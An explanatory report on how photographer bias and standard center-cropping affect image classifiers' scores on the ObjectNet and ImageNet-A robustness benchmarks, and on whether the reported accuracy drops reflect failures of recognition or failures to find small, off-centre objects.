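# Image framing as a spurious cue in robustness tests for vision models

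## How photographs are framed and how a classifier receives them

Image classification is the task of giving an image one label from a fixed list, such as "kettle" or "sea lion". A classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that learns this task from a large collection of images labelled by people. For a new image, it computes a score for every label on the list and gives the label with the highest score as its answer. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images on which that answer matches the human label. Most of this research uses ImageNet, a set of photographs from the internet. Its usual version has 1,000 classes, about 1.3 million training images and another 50,000 images held back for testing. *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (2019), by Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues, reports a top-1 accuracy of 77.0% on those held-back images for ResNet-50, a mid-sized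 network often used for comparison.

The held-back images come from the same sources as the training images, which makes them an ordinary test set. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test set contains images that differ systematically from the training images. Researchers use it to measure robustness, meaning how well a model performs on unfamiliar images. ObjectNet and ImageNet-A are OOD test sets for models trained on ImageNet. *Dataset Issues in Object Recognition* (Ponce, Berg and colleagues, 2006) describes an earlier contest that used both kinds of test set, the PASCAL challenge of 2005, in which entrants' systems had to recognise motorbikes, bicycles, cars and people. For the ordinary set, the organisers pooled images from existing collections and split them at random into training and test images. For the harder set, they gathered images from new sources, including Google image search and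 local photographs. The entrants did clearly worse on this set.

The new PASCAL images varied more in the size of the objects, their pose and the clutter around them. A single accuracy figure cannot separate the effects of these differences from the effect of an object's unfamiliar appearance, so such a drop does not by itself show that the models cannot recognise objects that look unfamiliar.

### Framing, spurious cues and confounds

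Framing means where the labelled object lies in the image, how much of the image it fills, and how much of the surrounding scene the image includes. A kettle can fill a picture or stand at the far end of the worktop in a picture of a whole kitchen. Photographer bias is the habit of centring the subject and making it large. For example, a parent photographing a child on a beach points the camera at the child and walks closer.

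A spurious cue is a feature that helps predict the label in some dataset without being part of what the label means. *Corner Cases* (Fatima, Jung and Keuper, 2025) gives the example of sea lions, which tend to appear near water. A model that has learned to associate the two will usually classify sea lions on a shore correctly, but may well fail on one photographed away from water.

Framing fits this definition less obviously than water does. If photographers centre both kettles and sea lions, an object's position doesn't help a model tell them apart. But centring makes it predictable where the evidence for the label will be, so a model that gives most weight to the middle of the image can ignore a lot of clutter with little loss of accuracy, as long as the objects are centred. Framing can also indicate the class directly when classes are usually framed differently, and Fatima and colleagues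 found that ImageNet's classes differ in how central and how large their objects are.

A confound is a factor that varies together with the factor under test, so that one score cannot separate their effects. A runner who tests new shoes downhill and old ones uphill can't tell from the times which shoes are faster. Similarly, if the unusual objects in a test set are also small and off-centre, a classifier's score cannot separate the effect of their unusualness from that of their size and position.

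### The evidence that photographers centre their subjects

Much of the evidence on photographer bias comes from research on where people look. People looking at a picture on a screen fix their gaze on its middle earlier and more often than on its edges. Vision researchers call this "center bias", but this report uses that phrase for a property of datasets and calls the viewers' tendency "central gaze". One explanation for central gaze is that photographers put the interesting things in the middle.

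Tatler tested that explanation in *The central fixation bias in scene viewing* (2007). According to the summary in *Behavioral biases when viewing multiplexed scenes*, observers favoured the middle even in images whose content lay mostly to one side. So centred content cannot be the only reason people look at the middle of an image.

In *Quantifying center bias of observers in free viewing of dynamic natural scenes*, Tseng, Carmi and colleagues (2009) tried to measure how much each of several causes contributes to viewers' tendency to look at the center. They recorded the eye movements of 17 people watching 40 video clips that cut abruptly to a new scene every two to four seconds. Five other people, who did not know the purpose of the study, rated the clips for photographer bias. In a further experiment, with five participants, the team moved the video around a large screen to separate the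 middle of the picture from the middle of the display. Central gaze correlated strongly with the ratings of photographer bias. The viewers' strategy just after a cut also influenced it, while the position of the screen and the mechanics of the eye contributed very little.

These results conflict, and *Salient objects dominate the central fixation bias when orienting toward images* offers two possible reasons: Tatler used still images where Tseng and colleagues used video, and low-level image features differ from the elements that a human rater finds interesting. The disagreement is about viewers, and there is little dispute about the photographs themselves. *Behavioral biases when viewing multiplexed scenes* attributes centred content to the rules of composition that photographers follow, and Mairon and Ben-Shahar (2025), in *Stimulus Center Bias Persists Irrespective of Its Position on the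 Display*, likewise assume that objects of interest are nearer the middle than the edge in most natural images. This evidence supports a general tendency, but data from five raters and 40 video clips cannot establish how centred ImageNet is. That requires measuring the objects in ImageNet.

Some findings from this literature apply fairly directly to classifiers. Mairon and Ben-Shahar point out that in most earlier experiments the middle of the picture, the middle of the screen, the marker that viewers fixate beforehand and the direction of the head all coincide, which confounds their effects on gaze. To separate them, they showed 360 scene images to 20 students, with the marker at any of nine positions and the image at one of three distances to its left or right. Gaze went to the middle of the image wherever the image appeared, although the distance from the marker made a difference.

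In *Quantifying the relative influence of photographer bias and viewing strategy*, Borji, Sihite and Itti (2011) compared 30 programs that predict where people will look. A baseline that predicted a blob in the middle of every picture, regardless of content, did better than many of them. A good score on those datasets was therefore weak evidence that a program had analysed the picture at all.

### Early warnings about datasets

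Computer vision researchers noticed the same framing in their own collections. Ponce and colleagues examined Caltech-101, a set of 101 object classes that was then the standard test, and reported that its objects take up most of the image and sit roughly in the middle. To show this, Torralba, one of the team, shrank all the images in each class to the same size and averaged them pixel by pixel. For many classes, a person could still recognise the object in the average. If the objects had varied freely in position and pose, each average would have been a roughly even blur. The PASCAL images of 2006, averaged the same way, gave much more even blurs.

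On Caltech-101, a baseline that only compared small greyscale versions of the images with one another scored 16%, and a purpose-built recognition method from 2004 scored 17%. Guessing would score about 1%. Pixel-by-pixel comparison benefits a great deal from objects that always lie in the same place at the same size, which would help explain the baseline's score.

Ponce and colleagues identified two consequences of regular framing. Some algorithms may exploit it and then fail when it is gone. The other consequence, which gets less attention, is that a method able to handle objects of any size gains no advantage from that ability on such images. The benchmark therefore hides real progress and also makes weak methods look better than they are.

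They also summarised an experiment on the PASCAL sets by J. Zhang and others, who trained a classifier on the background alone, with every feature inside the object's outline removed. The background was often enough to determine the class on the ordinary test set, but it was much less informative on the OOD set, which came from new sources, and the classifier was close to chance there for bicycles. The OOD set was therefore harder partly because its backgrounds revealed less about the class. However, adding the original backgrounds to the object features did not raise accuracy above what the object features achieved alone, so a dataset can contain a spurious cue that a given classifier does not need. The methods also predate deep learning, so the result is only a precedent for today's networks.

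In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Torralba and Efros trained a simple classifier to tell which of twelve well-known datasets an image came from, using 1,000 images from each. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing. They then repeated the test with cropped pictures of cars from five datasets. Cropping removes most of the differences in framing, but the classifier was still right 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Collectors' choices evidently make datasets differ in more than framing. For example, one collection favoured side views of cars and another favoured racing cars.

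They also trained classifiers on one dataset and tested them on others. For deciding whether an image contains a car, scores, measured by average precision, averaged 53.4% when the training and test images came from the same dataset and 27.5% when they came from different ones. Caltech-101 did worst. A classifier trained on it fell from 96.9% on its own dataset to 26.7% on the others, while one trained on PASCAL fell only from 35.2% to 32.6%.

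Torralba and Efros suggested four causes for drops of this kind: the choice of which images to collect, inconsistent labels, unrepresentative examples of what is *not* a car, and "capture bias", photographers' tendency to take pictures of an object in similar ways. They did not measure how much each contributes, but they noted that capture bias might be similar across datasets. If so, moving from one collection of internet photographs to another would not remove the shared habit, and the test would not reveal a model's dependence on it.

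### The standard crop

Photographs come in many shapes and sizes, while a classifier usually takes a small square of fixed size. The usual preparation of a test image, which *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes as standard, has two steps:

1. Resize the photograph so that its shorter side measures 256 pixels, keeping its proportions.
2. Keep the central square of 224 by 224 pixels and discard the rest.

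Cropping an image to its centre assumes that the subject is near the middle. Touvron and colleagues remark that this choice reflects photographers' bias towards centring what matters.

How much the crop discards depends on the shape of the photograph. The crop always keeps 224/256, or 87.5%, of the shorter side. If the longer side is *a* times the shorter, the resized photograph has 256 × 256*a* pixels, so the crop keeps (224/256)² / *a* of them, or about 0.766 / *a*.

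| Shape of photograph | Size after resizing (pixels) | Share of longer side kept | Share of area kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 256 × 256 | 87.5% | 77% |
| 4:3 | 341 × 256 | 66% | 57% |
| 3:2 | 384 × 256 | 58% | 51% |
| 16:9 | 455 × 256 | 49% | 43% |

In a 3:2 photograph of a kitchen labelled "kettle", the crop removes about 21% of the width from each side. A kettle that spans 4% to 16% of the width, measured from the left edge, is lost entirely. The classifier then receives a picture of a cooker and some cupboards, and could get the label right only by guessing from the surroundings. If the kettle spans 15% to 27% instead, about half of it remains.

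A kettle in the middle of the photograph survives the crop, but it may be tiny if the photographer stood at the far end of the room. If the original photograph measures 6,000 by 4,000 pixels and the kettle 600 by 600, resizing shrinks the kettle to about 38 by 38, reducing its area from 360,000 pixels to about 1,500. The kettle then fills roughly 3% of the crop, up from 1.5% of the photograph, because the crop discards some of the surroundings. In a close-up where the kettle measures 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, the classifier would receive a kettle of 128 by 128, about a third of the crop. If the classifier gets both the missing kettle and the tiny kettle wrong, top-1 accuracy records them the same way, as wrong answers.

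These settings vary between models. CLIP, a family of models that match images with text, commonly resizes the shorter side of a photograph directly to 224 pixels and then takes the central square, as Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*. This keeps all of a square photograph and 67% of the area of a 3:2 photograph. *Going deeper with Image Transformers* (2021) also keeps the full shorter side for its own models and compares this with the usual 87.5%. The change moved top-1 accuracy on ImageNet by 0.3 percentage points or less, mostly upwards, which is about what one would expect if the outer band of an ImageNet photograph seldom holds the decisive evidence. But keeping more of the scene in a crop of the same size also makes every object slightly smaller, and the effects of these two changes could partly cancel.

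### Why objects look larger in training

During training, engineers usually prepare images differently, with random resized cropping. Each time a photograph is used, the software selects a rectangle at a random position in it and resizes the rectangle to the fixed input size. In common settings, the rectangle covers between 8% and 100% of the photograph's area. The network therefore receives a different crop on each pass, so the same set of photographs provides more varied training examples and shows objects at many scales. A network has no built-in ability to recognize a kettle at different sizes and has to learn this from examples.

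The side effect, which Touvron and colleagues worked out, is that the two preparations show objects at different sizes. A smaller rectangle means more enlargement. For a square photograph, let σ be the side of the training rectangle as a fraction of the photograph's side. Training then enlarges the object in proportion to 224/σ, and the standard crop in proportion to 256, so

size at test / size in training = σ × 256/224.

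When the training rectangle covers the whole photograph (σ = 1), the object is about 14% larger at test time than in training. When it covers the minimum of 8% of the area, σ is 0.28, and the object is about a third as tall and wide at test time as in training. Touvron and colleagues put the ratio of test size to training size at about 0.80, averaged over the random crops. The crop areas are consistent with this. As *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* (2020) notes, the test crop keeps 77% of a square image, more than the average training crop, which keeps 54% if areas are spread evenly between 8% and 100%.

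This mismatch costs accuracy even on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Touvron and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on 224-pixel crops and, without changing the model, tested it on larger crops:

| Side of test crop (pixels) | 128 | 224 | 256 | 288 | 320 | 384 | 448 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy (%) | 65.4 | 77.0 | 78.0 | 78.4 | 78.3 | 77.7 | 76.6 |

The best result comes at 288 pixels, where objects are 1.29 times as large as at 224, close to the factor of 1.25 that would cancel a ratio of 0.80. Apparent size seems to explain most of the gain better than the extra detail in a larger crop does. Detail alone does not explain why accuracy falls again beyond 320 pixels, though Touvron and colleagues point to a competing effect, since larger inputs also shift the statistics inside the network. They also report that, for a test at 224 pixels, training at 160 works better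 than training at 224, even though the test image gains no detail.

Random cropping also shifts objects within the frame, so the training images include off-centre and partly cut-off objects. But the crops do not cover all parts of the photograph equally often. A crop half as wide and half as high as the photograph always contains the photograph's midpoint. It contains a point at mid-height, one tenth of the way in from the left edge, only one time in five. Points near the corners are included even less often.

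Touvron and colleagues advise against correcting the size mismatch by enlarging the test photograph more and keeping the crop at 224 pixels, because the crop would then cover less of the photograph. Photographers have often framed the object well already, and a tighter crop may show only a detail of it or miss it. A tighter crop would be an improvement, though, for the kettle at the far end of the kitchen.

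## Three readings of a low robustness score

ImageNet classifiers scored very low when researchers first tested them on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. Researchers accept the scores but disagree about what caused them, partly because of how the two datasets were built. The ObjectNet team controlled three properties of its photographs but not framing, while the ImageNet-A team selected images that a classifier had misclassified.

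### The making of ObjectNet

People post photographs they think are worth showing, so internet collections contain few images of objects in unusual positions or places, such as a chair lying on its back in a bathroom. To try to remove this bias, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, paid workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to photograph objects in their own homes. For each photograph, software randomly chose one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of three camera angles (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 rotations of the object.

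A worker chose one of ten objects that the software offered. The software described the object briefly, almost always without a picture, because a picture might have steered workers towards a typical example. The worker's phone then showed a rectangular box rotating into the required pose, with its faces labelled, for example as the front and top of a chair. Finally the box appeared over the live camera image, and the worker lined the object up with it and took the photograph.

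The 5,982 workers sent in 95,824 photographs, and the team threw out about 48% of them. Many of those showed a picture of the object on a screen, which models classify very easily. The remaining 50,000 cover 313 classes of household object, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. ObjectNet is only a test set, and its terms forbid training models on it.

The instructions dealt with framing only indirectly. Barbu and colleagues write that they did not ask workers to put the object in a particular part of the room or to keep the background clear, and they mention no instruction about how large the object should appear. The box on the screen probably influenced framing most. If the box was in the middle of the screen, a worker who lined up a teapot with it would centre the teapot, and one who fitted the teapot to the box would also set its size. But the paper does not give the box's position or size,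 and workers were told to ignore its proportions, so it is unclear how much the box constrained the framing.

Barbu and colleagues describe the objects in ObjectNet as "highly centralized", rarely hidden behind other things, and often against backgrounds with little clutter. They consider ObjectNet easier than ImageNet in these respects, but offer no measurements. Their description also leaves out object size, and a centered object can still fill only 2% of a photograph.

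They then tested six ImageNet-trained classifiers, published between 2012 and 2018, on the 113 shared classes. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet pictures of the same classes. The drop was similar for top-1 and top-5 accuracy, the latter of which counts an image as correct if the right label is among the model's five highest-scoring ones. ResNet-152, a larger relative of ResNet-50, reached a top-1 accuracy of 29%.

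### The making of ImageNet-A

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) worried instead that a spurious cue, such as the green pasture behind a cow, can make a model look better than it is. Deleting every image that an existing classifier gets right should also remove the images it solves with such an easy cue. They called the remaining images natural adversarial examples, meaning unaltered photographs that fool a classifier, and built the set in six steps.

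1. They chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, such that confusing two of them would be a serious mistake. Taking a Persian cat for a candle is serious in this sense, and taking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier is not.
2. They downloaded photographs that users had tagged with these classes, mainly from iNaturalist, a website for sightings of animals and plants, and from the photo-sharing site Flickr.
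3. They ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each photograph, and deleted the photograph if either version got any crop right.
4. They also deleted it if either version gave the correct class a confidence above 15%. Confidence here means the share of the model's total belief, adding up to 100% over all the classes, that it puts on one of them.
5. They limited each type of confusion to 15 images, because a few types, such as Persian cat for lynx, would otherwise have dominated the set.
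6. Graduate students who had memorised the classes picked clear images that showed only one of them.

The team downloaded 81,413 photographs of dragonflies. Keeping only those the classifiers got wrong left 8,925, and limiting repeated confusions cut that to 1,452. The students picked 80 of these, about one in a thousand of the photographs downloaded. The whole set has 7,500 images.

ImageNet-A's images were chosen using the mistakes of its filter model, a pair of ResNet-50s. The filter model's own score on the set is therefore close to zero by construction and doesn't measure its robustness. Other models' scores are more informative. A ResNet-50 that the team trained afresh got 2.17%, and DenseNet-121, which has a different design, got about 2%. Ordinary classifiers usually reach at least 90% on ImageNet's own pictures of the same 200 classes, so many networks evidently share the filter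 model's mistakes.

A filter of this kind keeps an image the classifier got wrong, whether the dragonfly has an odd shape or is very small in the photograph. The ten crops probably also make the filter keep some kinds of framing more often than others. In the usual procedure they are the four corners and the middle of the resized photograph, plus the mirror image of each. A large dragonfly near the left edge of a wide photograph would fall inside the left-hand crops, and if the filter model recognised it there, the photograph was removed. None of the crops enlarges anything, so a tiny dragonfly stays tiny in all ten. The filter therefore probably leaves more photographs that are hard because the object is small than photographs that are hard only because it is off-centre. The students' preference for clear images would reduce the number of photographs with the very smallest objects, though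 it's hard to tell by how much.

### The makers' reading: models fail on unusual objects and scenes

The makers of both datasets read the low scores as failures of recognition. Barbu and colleagues write that "Detectors seem to fail to capture the same generalizable features that humans use", using "detectors" to mean classifiers, a usage a critic soon objected to. On this reading, a network trained on upright chairs in dining rooms has learned something narrower than what a chair is, so it fails to recognize a chair on its side.

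Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate images for ImageNet-A and described several kinds of mistake. Networks apply a concept too broadly, using "tricycle" for bicycles and circles, and "digital clock" for keyboards and calculators. They rely on colour and texture, and they associate a class with its usual surroundings, answering "hummingbird" for a bird feeder or "nail" for a piece of wood. For photographs of one swimming alligator, the predictions included a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. Hendrycks and colleagues count a model's susceptibility to the background as one of the weaknesses that the test should expose.

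People do far better than the models did. Seven annotators reached about 95% on ObjectNet in a preliminary test, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate about 90% for their graduate students on ImageNet-A. Most of these images therefore contain enough information for a person to recognise the object. Models that did better on ImageNet also did better on ObjectNet, but the gap between the two scores stayed about the same from 2012 to 2018.

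Barbu and colleagues have more direct evidence that their three controls caused the drop. They compared ResNet-152's accuracy under the best and worst conditions for each class, and found gaps of about 15 points for the room, 20 for the rotation and 15 for the camera angle. They report that accuracy mostly returns to the level seen on ImageNet when only the better conditions are kept. NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, posted its reviews on its *ObjectNet* page (2019). One reviewer argued there that the recovery rules out some other variable, such as lighting, as the main cause of the drop.

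That conclusion seems too strong, because the team's procedure produces a gap even when the conditions make no difference. The team ranked the conditions from best to worst separately for each class and then averaged over classes. Suppose a class has 160 photographs, 40 from each of four rooms, and a model has a 29% chance of classifying each photograph correctly, whatever the room. Its measured accuracy in each room will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.29 × 0.71 / 40), or about 7 points. The best room will then beat the worst by about 15 points on average, which is as large as the gap that Barbu and colleagues report. Chance produces a smaller gap for classes that the model almost always gets wrong, so it may not explain the whole reported gap, but it could explain much of it. Picking the better conditions inflates the recovered accuracy in the same way.

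A second difficulty is that framing can vary along with the controls, and even unlimited data would not fix this. A photographer may have to stand closer in a washroom than in a living room, and a view from above replaces a cluttered shelf with a plain floor. A difference between rooms or camera angles could therefore be partly due to object size or clutter.

Barbu and colleagues also made a one-time exception to their rule against training on ObjectNet. They fine-tuned ResNet-152 on part of the dataset, which means they trained the existing model a little further on new images. Eight images per class raised its accuracy on shared classes from 29% to 39%, and 64 images per class raised it to 50%. On eleven other datasets, eight images per class had raised accuracy by about 37 points. Barbu and colleagues concluded that the controls make ObjectNet difficult, since a model cannot quickly learn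 how its pictures look. But they retrained only the network's last layer. In a ResNet, this layer receives features already averaged over the whole image, so retraining it can do little to make the network concentrate on a small object. The result fits a framing problem about as well as a rotation problem.

### The critics' reading: the score mixes recognising with finding

In *ObjectNet Dataset*, the first of the critiques discussed here, Ali Borji (2020) praises the dataset but says the study has a "major flaw" because it does not distinguish object recognition from object detection. By recognition, he means naming an object that one has been given. Detection means finding the objects in a scene, drawing a box around each and naming it. The two tasks have their own models, datasets and measures of success. Barbu and colleagues called their models detectors, but these models only recognise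 objects, and the team applied them to whole scenes.

Borji supports the distinction with several observations. ImageNet pictures often show a single object from close up, while scenes in detection datasets contain several smaller objects. ObjectNet seemed to him more like the detection datasets, although he had not counted the objects. A scene with several objects also has several correct descriptions but only one official label. If a photograph labelled "teapot" also shows a microwave, top-1 accuracy counts the answer "microwave" as wrong. Each object in a scene can also change its position, size and pose independently of the others, so the number of possible scenes grows much faster than the number of possible views of one object.

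Borji also questions the comparison with people. The annotators who reached 95% had to say which objects were present in a scene, so they could presumably name the microwave, the mug and the teapot, while a classifier gets a single answer. People also move their eyes to look directly at one object at a time, while a classifier gets one fixed view. He proposed a separate test in which the model receives a box around each object and only has to label what is inside.

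The original results partly answer the objection about labels. If accuracy fell mainly because models named another object in the scene, allowing five guesses should help a good deal, because the teapot could come second or third. Yet the drop was about as large for top-5 accuracy as for top-1. Borji grants that the top-5 measure deals with multiple objects to some extent. But extra guesses don't help if the teapot is so small that the network extracts no useful features from it, so the objection about size holds up better.

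When Borji ran classifiers on the labelled object alone, their accuracy on ObjectNet rose considerably, but he judged that it would still be at least 15 points lower than on ImageNet. He returned to the reanalysis in an ICLR paper, *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification* (Borji, 2021). He explains there that he chose ObjectNet because test sets derived from ImageNet, in which he includes ImageNet-A, might have inherited its biases.

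Li, Li and colleagues (2021) raised a similar objection to ImageNet-A in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*. They understood the dataset's makers to blame mainly occlusion (something in front of the object), image corruption and unusual angles, and they proposed the background as a further cause. They compared stingrays and red foxes in the two sets and noticed three differences. The ImageNet-A pictures contained more distracting things, such as a digital clock, and had stranger settings, with stingrays on the shore or in the air. The objects, especially the foxes, also filled much less of the picture. Li and colleagues report the same differences throughout ImageNet-A.

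One analysis used Grad-CAM, a method that marks the image regions contributing most to a given label, on 100 random ImageNet-A images and a network called ResNeXt50, which got 6% of them right. In about 70% of the images it got wrong, the regions behind the wrong answer did not overlap the object at all. For the *correct* label, Grad-CAM had a good chance of marking the object. This suggests that the network often had some evidence for the right answer but gave more weight to evidence from elsewhere in the image.

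The 70% figure is weaker support than it looks, because the map will look the same whether the network has overlooked an oddly shaped stingray or cannot recognise it. A network that cannot recognise the stingray gets little evidence from it, so its answer will come from the background by default. The marks for the correct label are better evidence, but Li and colleagues give only examples of them, not a count. They also judged the overlap by eye.

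Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, extended the criticism from the drop in scores to the later gains. By then, scores on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet had risen a great deal. In their own tests with ordinary image preparation, a large CLIP model scored 71% on the first and 66% on the second. Based on a study of many zoom settings, they suggested that improvements on these benchmarks "may be attributed to learning to zoom to the center" rather than to better recognition of unusual objects. They mean that a network may give weight to one region and ignore the rest, as if it had cropped the picture, and that newer networks may do this better than older ones without describing the region any better.

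An earlier result from Hendrycks and colleagues is at least compatible with this suggestion. Extra training tricks raised a ResNet-50's score on ImageNet-A by about 5 points at best, while changes to the network's design could raise it more. One of the most effective changes was to replace the standard building blocks with those of Res2Net, a design meant to capture features at several scales, which raised the score from 2.2% to 14.6%. Hendrycks and colleagues saw such design changes as a promising path towards robust models. But a network that copes better with small objects would also score higher, and the score alone is not enough to tell this apart from greater robustness. Taesiri and colleagues found that classifiers trained on ImageNet failed on many of these images at every zoom setting, and concluded that unusual poses and styles also call for better features.

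A simplified calculation shows what the critics are worried about. Let *f* be the share of test images in which a model settles on the right object, and *r* the share of those in which it then names the object correctly. If lucky guesses are rare,

accuracy ≈ *f* × *r*.

A model with *f* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.4 scores 36%, and so does a model with *f* = 0.4 and *r* = 0.9. The first finds most objects but recognises few of them in unusual forms, while the second misses many objects but recognises nearly all of those it finds. Two models with quite different weaknesses can therefore get the same score. This calculation is a simplification, because a real network does not find and recognise objects in two separate steps. The two abilities also help each other, since an object is easier to find if the network can recognise it.

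### The case for keeping framing in the test

A low score can still be informative even if the critics are right that small objects and clutter explain much of the drop. A classifier in use will have to handle small and off-centre objects, and its user will want to know how often it fails on them.

Li and colleagues accept that an ideal classification model "should be tolerant of the unusual background and size of the objects". They consider only images with several kinds of object unsuitable for testing a classifier at all. But they argue on practical grounds for a test that also leaves out unusual backgrounds and object sizes. Engineers often build a classifier into a larger system, such as one for detection, in which another component proposes a box around each object. The classifier then receives only what is in the box, so it doesn't need to cope with a large background. Excluding the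 background from a test also makes it easier to see why a classifier fails, and therefore how to improve it.

The diagnostic argument seems sound to me for any use of the classifier, but the argument from larger systems depends on the use. A phone app that names plants works on pictures its users take, so photographer bias is still present when the app is used. A camera strapped to a tree photographs whatever walks past, at any distance and often half out of the frame. If its software has no component that proposes boxes, a score that leaves out framing will overstate how well the software will work.

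The makers of both sets had these broader uses in mind. Hendrycks and colleagues offer ImageNet-A as a measure for models deployed in "increasingly precarious real-world environments". Barbu and colleagues want test scores that predict what users will experience, and they point out that a user's own picture-taking habits may match no existing dataset and may change over time. One NeurIPS reviewer complained that ObjectNet lacked controls for occlusion and clutter, meaning that it was not hard enough in this respect. In the published paper, Barbu and colleagues promise future versions with more of both.

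Even so, a test that includes framing helps predict performance only if its framing resembles that of the intended use, and neither dataset was built to ensure this. The framing in ObjectNet depends on what workers did with a phone and a box on its screen. In ImageNet-A it depends on the filter model. If small dragonflies are common among the 80 dragonfly images that passed the filter, out of 81,413, that may be because a ResNet-50 is bad at them, and they need not be common in dragonfly photographs generally. Another NeurIPS reviewer declined to call ObjectNet a better evaluation than ImageNet without further evidence, and wondered whether choosing models by their ObjectNet score would yield models that cope with rotated objects in, say, a factory.

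Robustness tests can also demand too much of a model. Li and colleagues note that resizing can leave an object too small for the later layers of a network to represent, and that people fail to recognise many tiny objects too. A person who sees the earlier kitchen photograph at full size has far more information than a classifier that receives the shrunken kettle, so a fair comparison would show people the same small crop. Borji adds that human vision tolerates image changes only up to a point, and he doubts that we should want models to be completely unaffected by them.

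### Where the readings part

The three readings are partly compatible. Some of the drop can come from unusual poses and some from small objects, and a user may care about both. But the readings differ on four questions that experiments can address.

1. **How much of the drop is framing?** If researchers crop each test image to its object and the accuracy hardly changes, the makers' reading stands. If most of the drop disappears, the makers have largely measured something other than what they set out to measure. Cropping removes clutter and enlarges the object at the same time, so a good experiment has to separate these effects as well.
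2. **Do the test sets reward looking at the centre?** Barbu and colleagues regard centred objects as something that makes ObjectNet easier. Taesiri and colleagues regard them as a regularity that a model can exploit. If the regularity is strong, it also weakens the case for keeping framing in the test, because a set in which the object is always in the middle cannot show how a model copes with one near the edge.
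3. **Do classifiers depend on an object's position and size?** Centre bias in a test set gives no advantage to a model that finds the object equally well anywhere. To learn whether real models are like that, one has to move or shrink the same object within an image and see whether the answer changes.
4. **Does framing change which model looks more robust?** Engineers often use these scores to choose between models. If framing costs every model the same number of points, the ranking is safe even though the scores are too low. The two imaginary models above show how it could go otherwise. They tie at 36% on the original images, but on images cropped to the object, where *f* is close to 1, one would score about 40% and the other about 90%.

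## How much of the accuracy drop comes from framing

Researchers can measure the effect of framing fairly directly by cropping each test image to the labelled object and rerunning the classifier. Borji did this for ObjectNet in 2020, and Li and colleagues did it for ImageNet-A a year later. In most of their comparisons, accuracy rose by 10 to 30 points but stayed well below its level on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

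Cropping an image to a hand-drawn box around the labeled object removes clutter, enlarges the object (because the software resizes the crop to the network's usual input size), and restores an object that the standard crop may have cut off. It also indicates which object the label refers to, since the person drawing the box knows the label. The total gain in accuracy is therefore an estimate of the combined effect of all these changes, and measuring each one's share requires further experiments.

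### ObjectNet with boxes around the objects

Borji drew a box around the labelled object in 18,574 ObjectNet photographs, all those in the 113 classes shared with ImageNet. When several objects of the class were close together, like chairs around a table, he tried to include them all. He then tested six ImageNet-trained networks on the photographs, both whole and cropped to the box. Accuracy was 20 to 30 percentage points higher on the cropped photographs.

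Measured against the scores that Barbu and colleagues had published for whole photographs, though, the gain was only 10 to 15 points. The two figures differ because Borji's own scores on whole photographs were lower than the published ones. He did not have access to the original code, so he could not repeat the procedure exactly. He suspects that Barbu and colleagues prepared the images differently or used test-time augmentation, which runs the network on several altered copies of an image, such as different crops, and combines the answers. Borji did not use test-time augmentation.

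The larger figure measures the effect of the box alone, since nothing else changes. The smaller one also includes the loss from switching to a weaker procedure, so it probably understates the effect. But the larger figure may not apply to a stronger procedure. If Barbu and colleagues did combine several crops, some of those crops may have shown the object larger, and their scores would already include part of the benefit. Borji expected his boxes to improve their code's results by more than 10 points, but nobody had tested this when he wrote.

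A gap remains whichever figure is used. Barbu and colleagues reported a drop of 40 to 45 points from ImageNet, and the box scores are 10 to 15 points above theirs, so the networks are still roughly 25 to 35 points short. Cropping therefore recovers roughly a quarter to a third of the published drop. Borji also considered a more favourable case, in which boxes raise the published scores by as much as 30 points, and concluded that a gap of at least 15 points would remain. His arithmetic is slightly off, because subtracting 30 points from a drop of 40 to 45 leaves 10 to 15. "At least 15" fits the 25-point gain he considers elsewhere.

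The effect of framing varies widely between classes, which averages don't show. Bananas were the second-easiest class on the boxes, with an accuracy of 70.3%, but accuracy was only 26.9% on whole photographs. A banana looks much the same in most kitchens, so it seems likely that the networks could recognize bananas but failed to pick them out from everything else in the picture. Safety pins were the easiest class for almost every network, with or without boxes. Borji found that these photographs usually showed a single pin in somebody's hand, probably at a similar distance from the camera each time. A safety pin is tiny, so workers had to hold it up to the phone to make it visible, which in effect framed it well already.

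Unusual poses and rooms explain only part of the remaining 25 to 35 points. While drawing the boxes, Borji found wrong labels, objects half hidden by the hand holding them, dimly lit photographs, and a pet food container identifiable only by its text. Some classes are also easy to confuse, such as padlocks and combination locks. He gives examples of these problems but no counts, so it's unclear how many points they account for.

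Object detectors offer another check, because a detector has to locate the object and can do so at many sizes. Borji (2022), in *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection*, tested two detectors on 5,875 ObjectNet photographs from 29 classes. Both were trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes with a box around each object. The better one's average precision, a score that rises with objects correctly found and named and falls with false alarms, dropped from 51.2 on COCO to 23.9 on ObjectNet. Almost all the ObjectNet objects count as large by COCO's definition, and on large objects alone the score dropped from 64.8 to 24.7.

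This does not rule out small objects as the problem, because COCO defines "large" by the number of pixels. An object in a high-resolution phone picture can therefore count as large while filling only a small part of the image. Each ObjectNet photograph also has a box around only one object, so a detector that correctly finds a second banana or a mug beside the teapot may lose points. The result gives some support to the makers' reading, but the size of the drop is hard to interpret.

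### ImageNet-A with detectors and hand-drawn boxes

Li and colleagues also began with detectors, but used them as classifiers. Their detector, Faster R-CNN, proposes regions likely to contain an object and then classifies each one, using an ordinary classification network to extract features. They counted the detector's most confident label anywhere in an image as its answer. With ResNeXt-101 as the underlying network, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 5.85% for the plain classifier to 22.31% for the detector.

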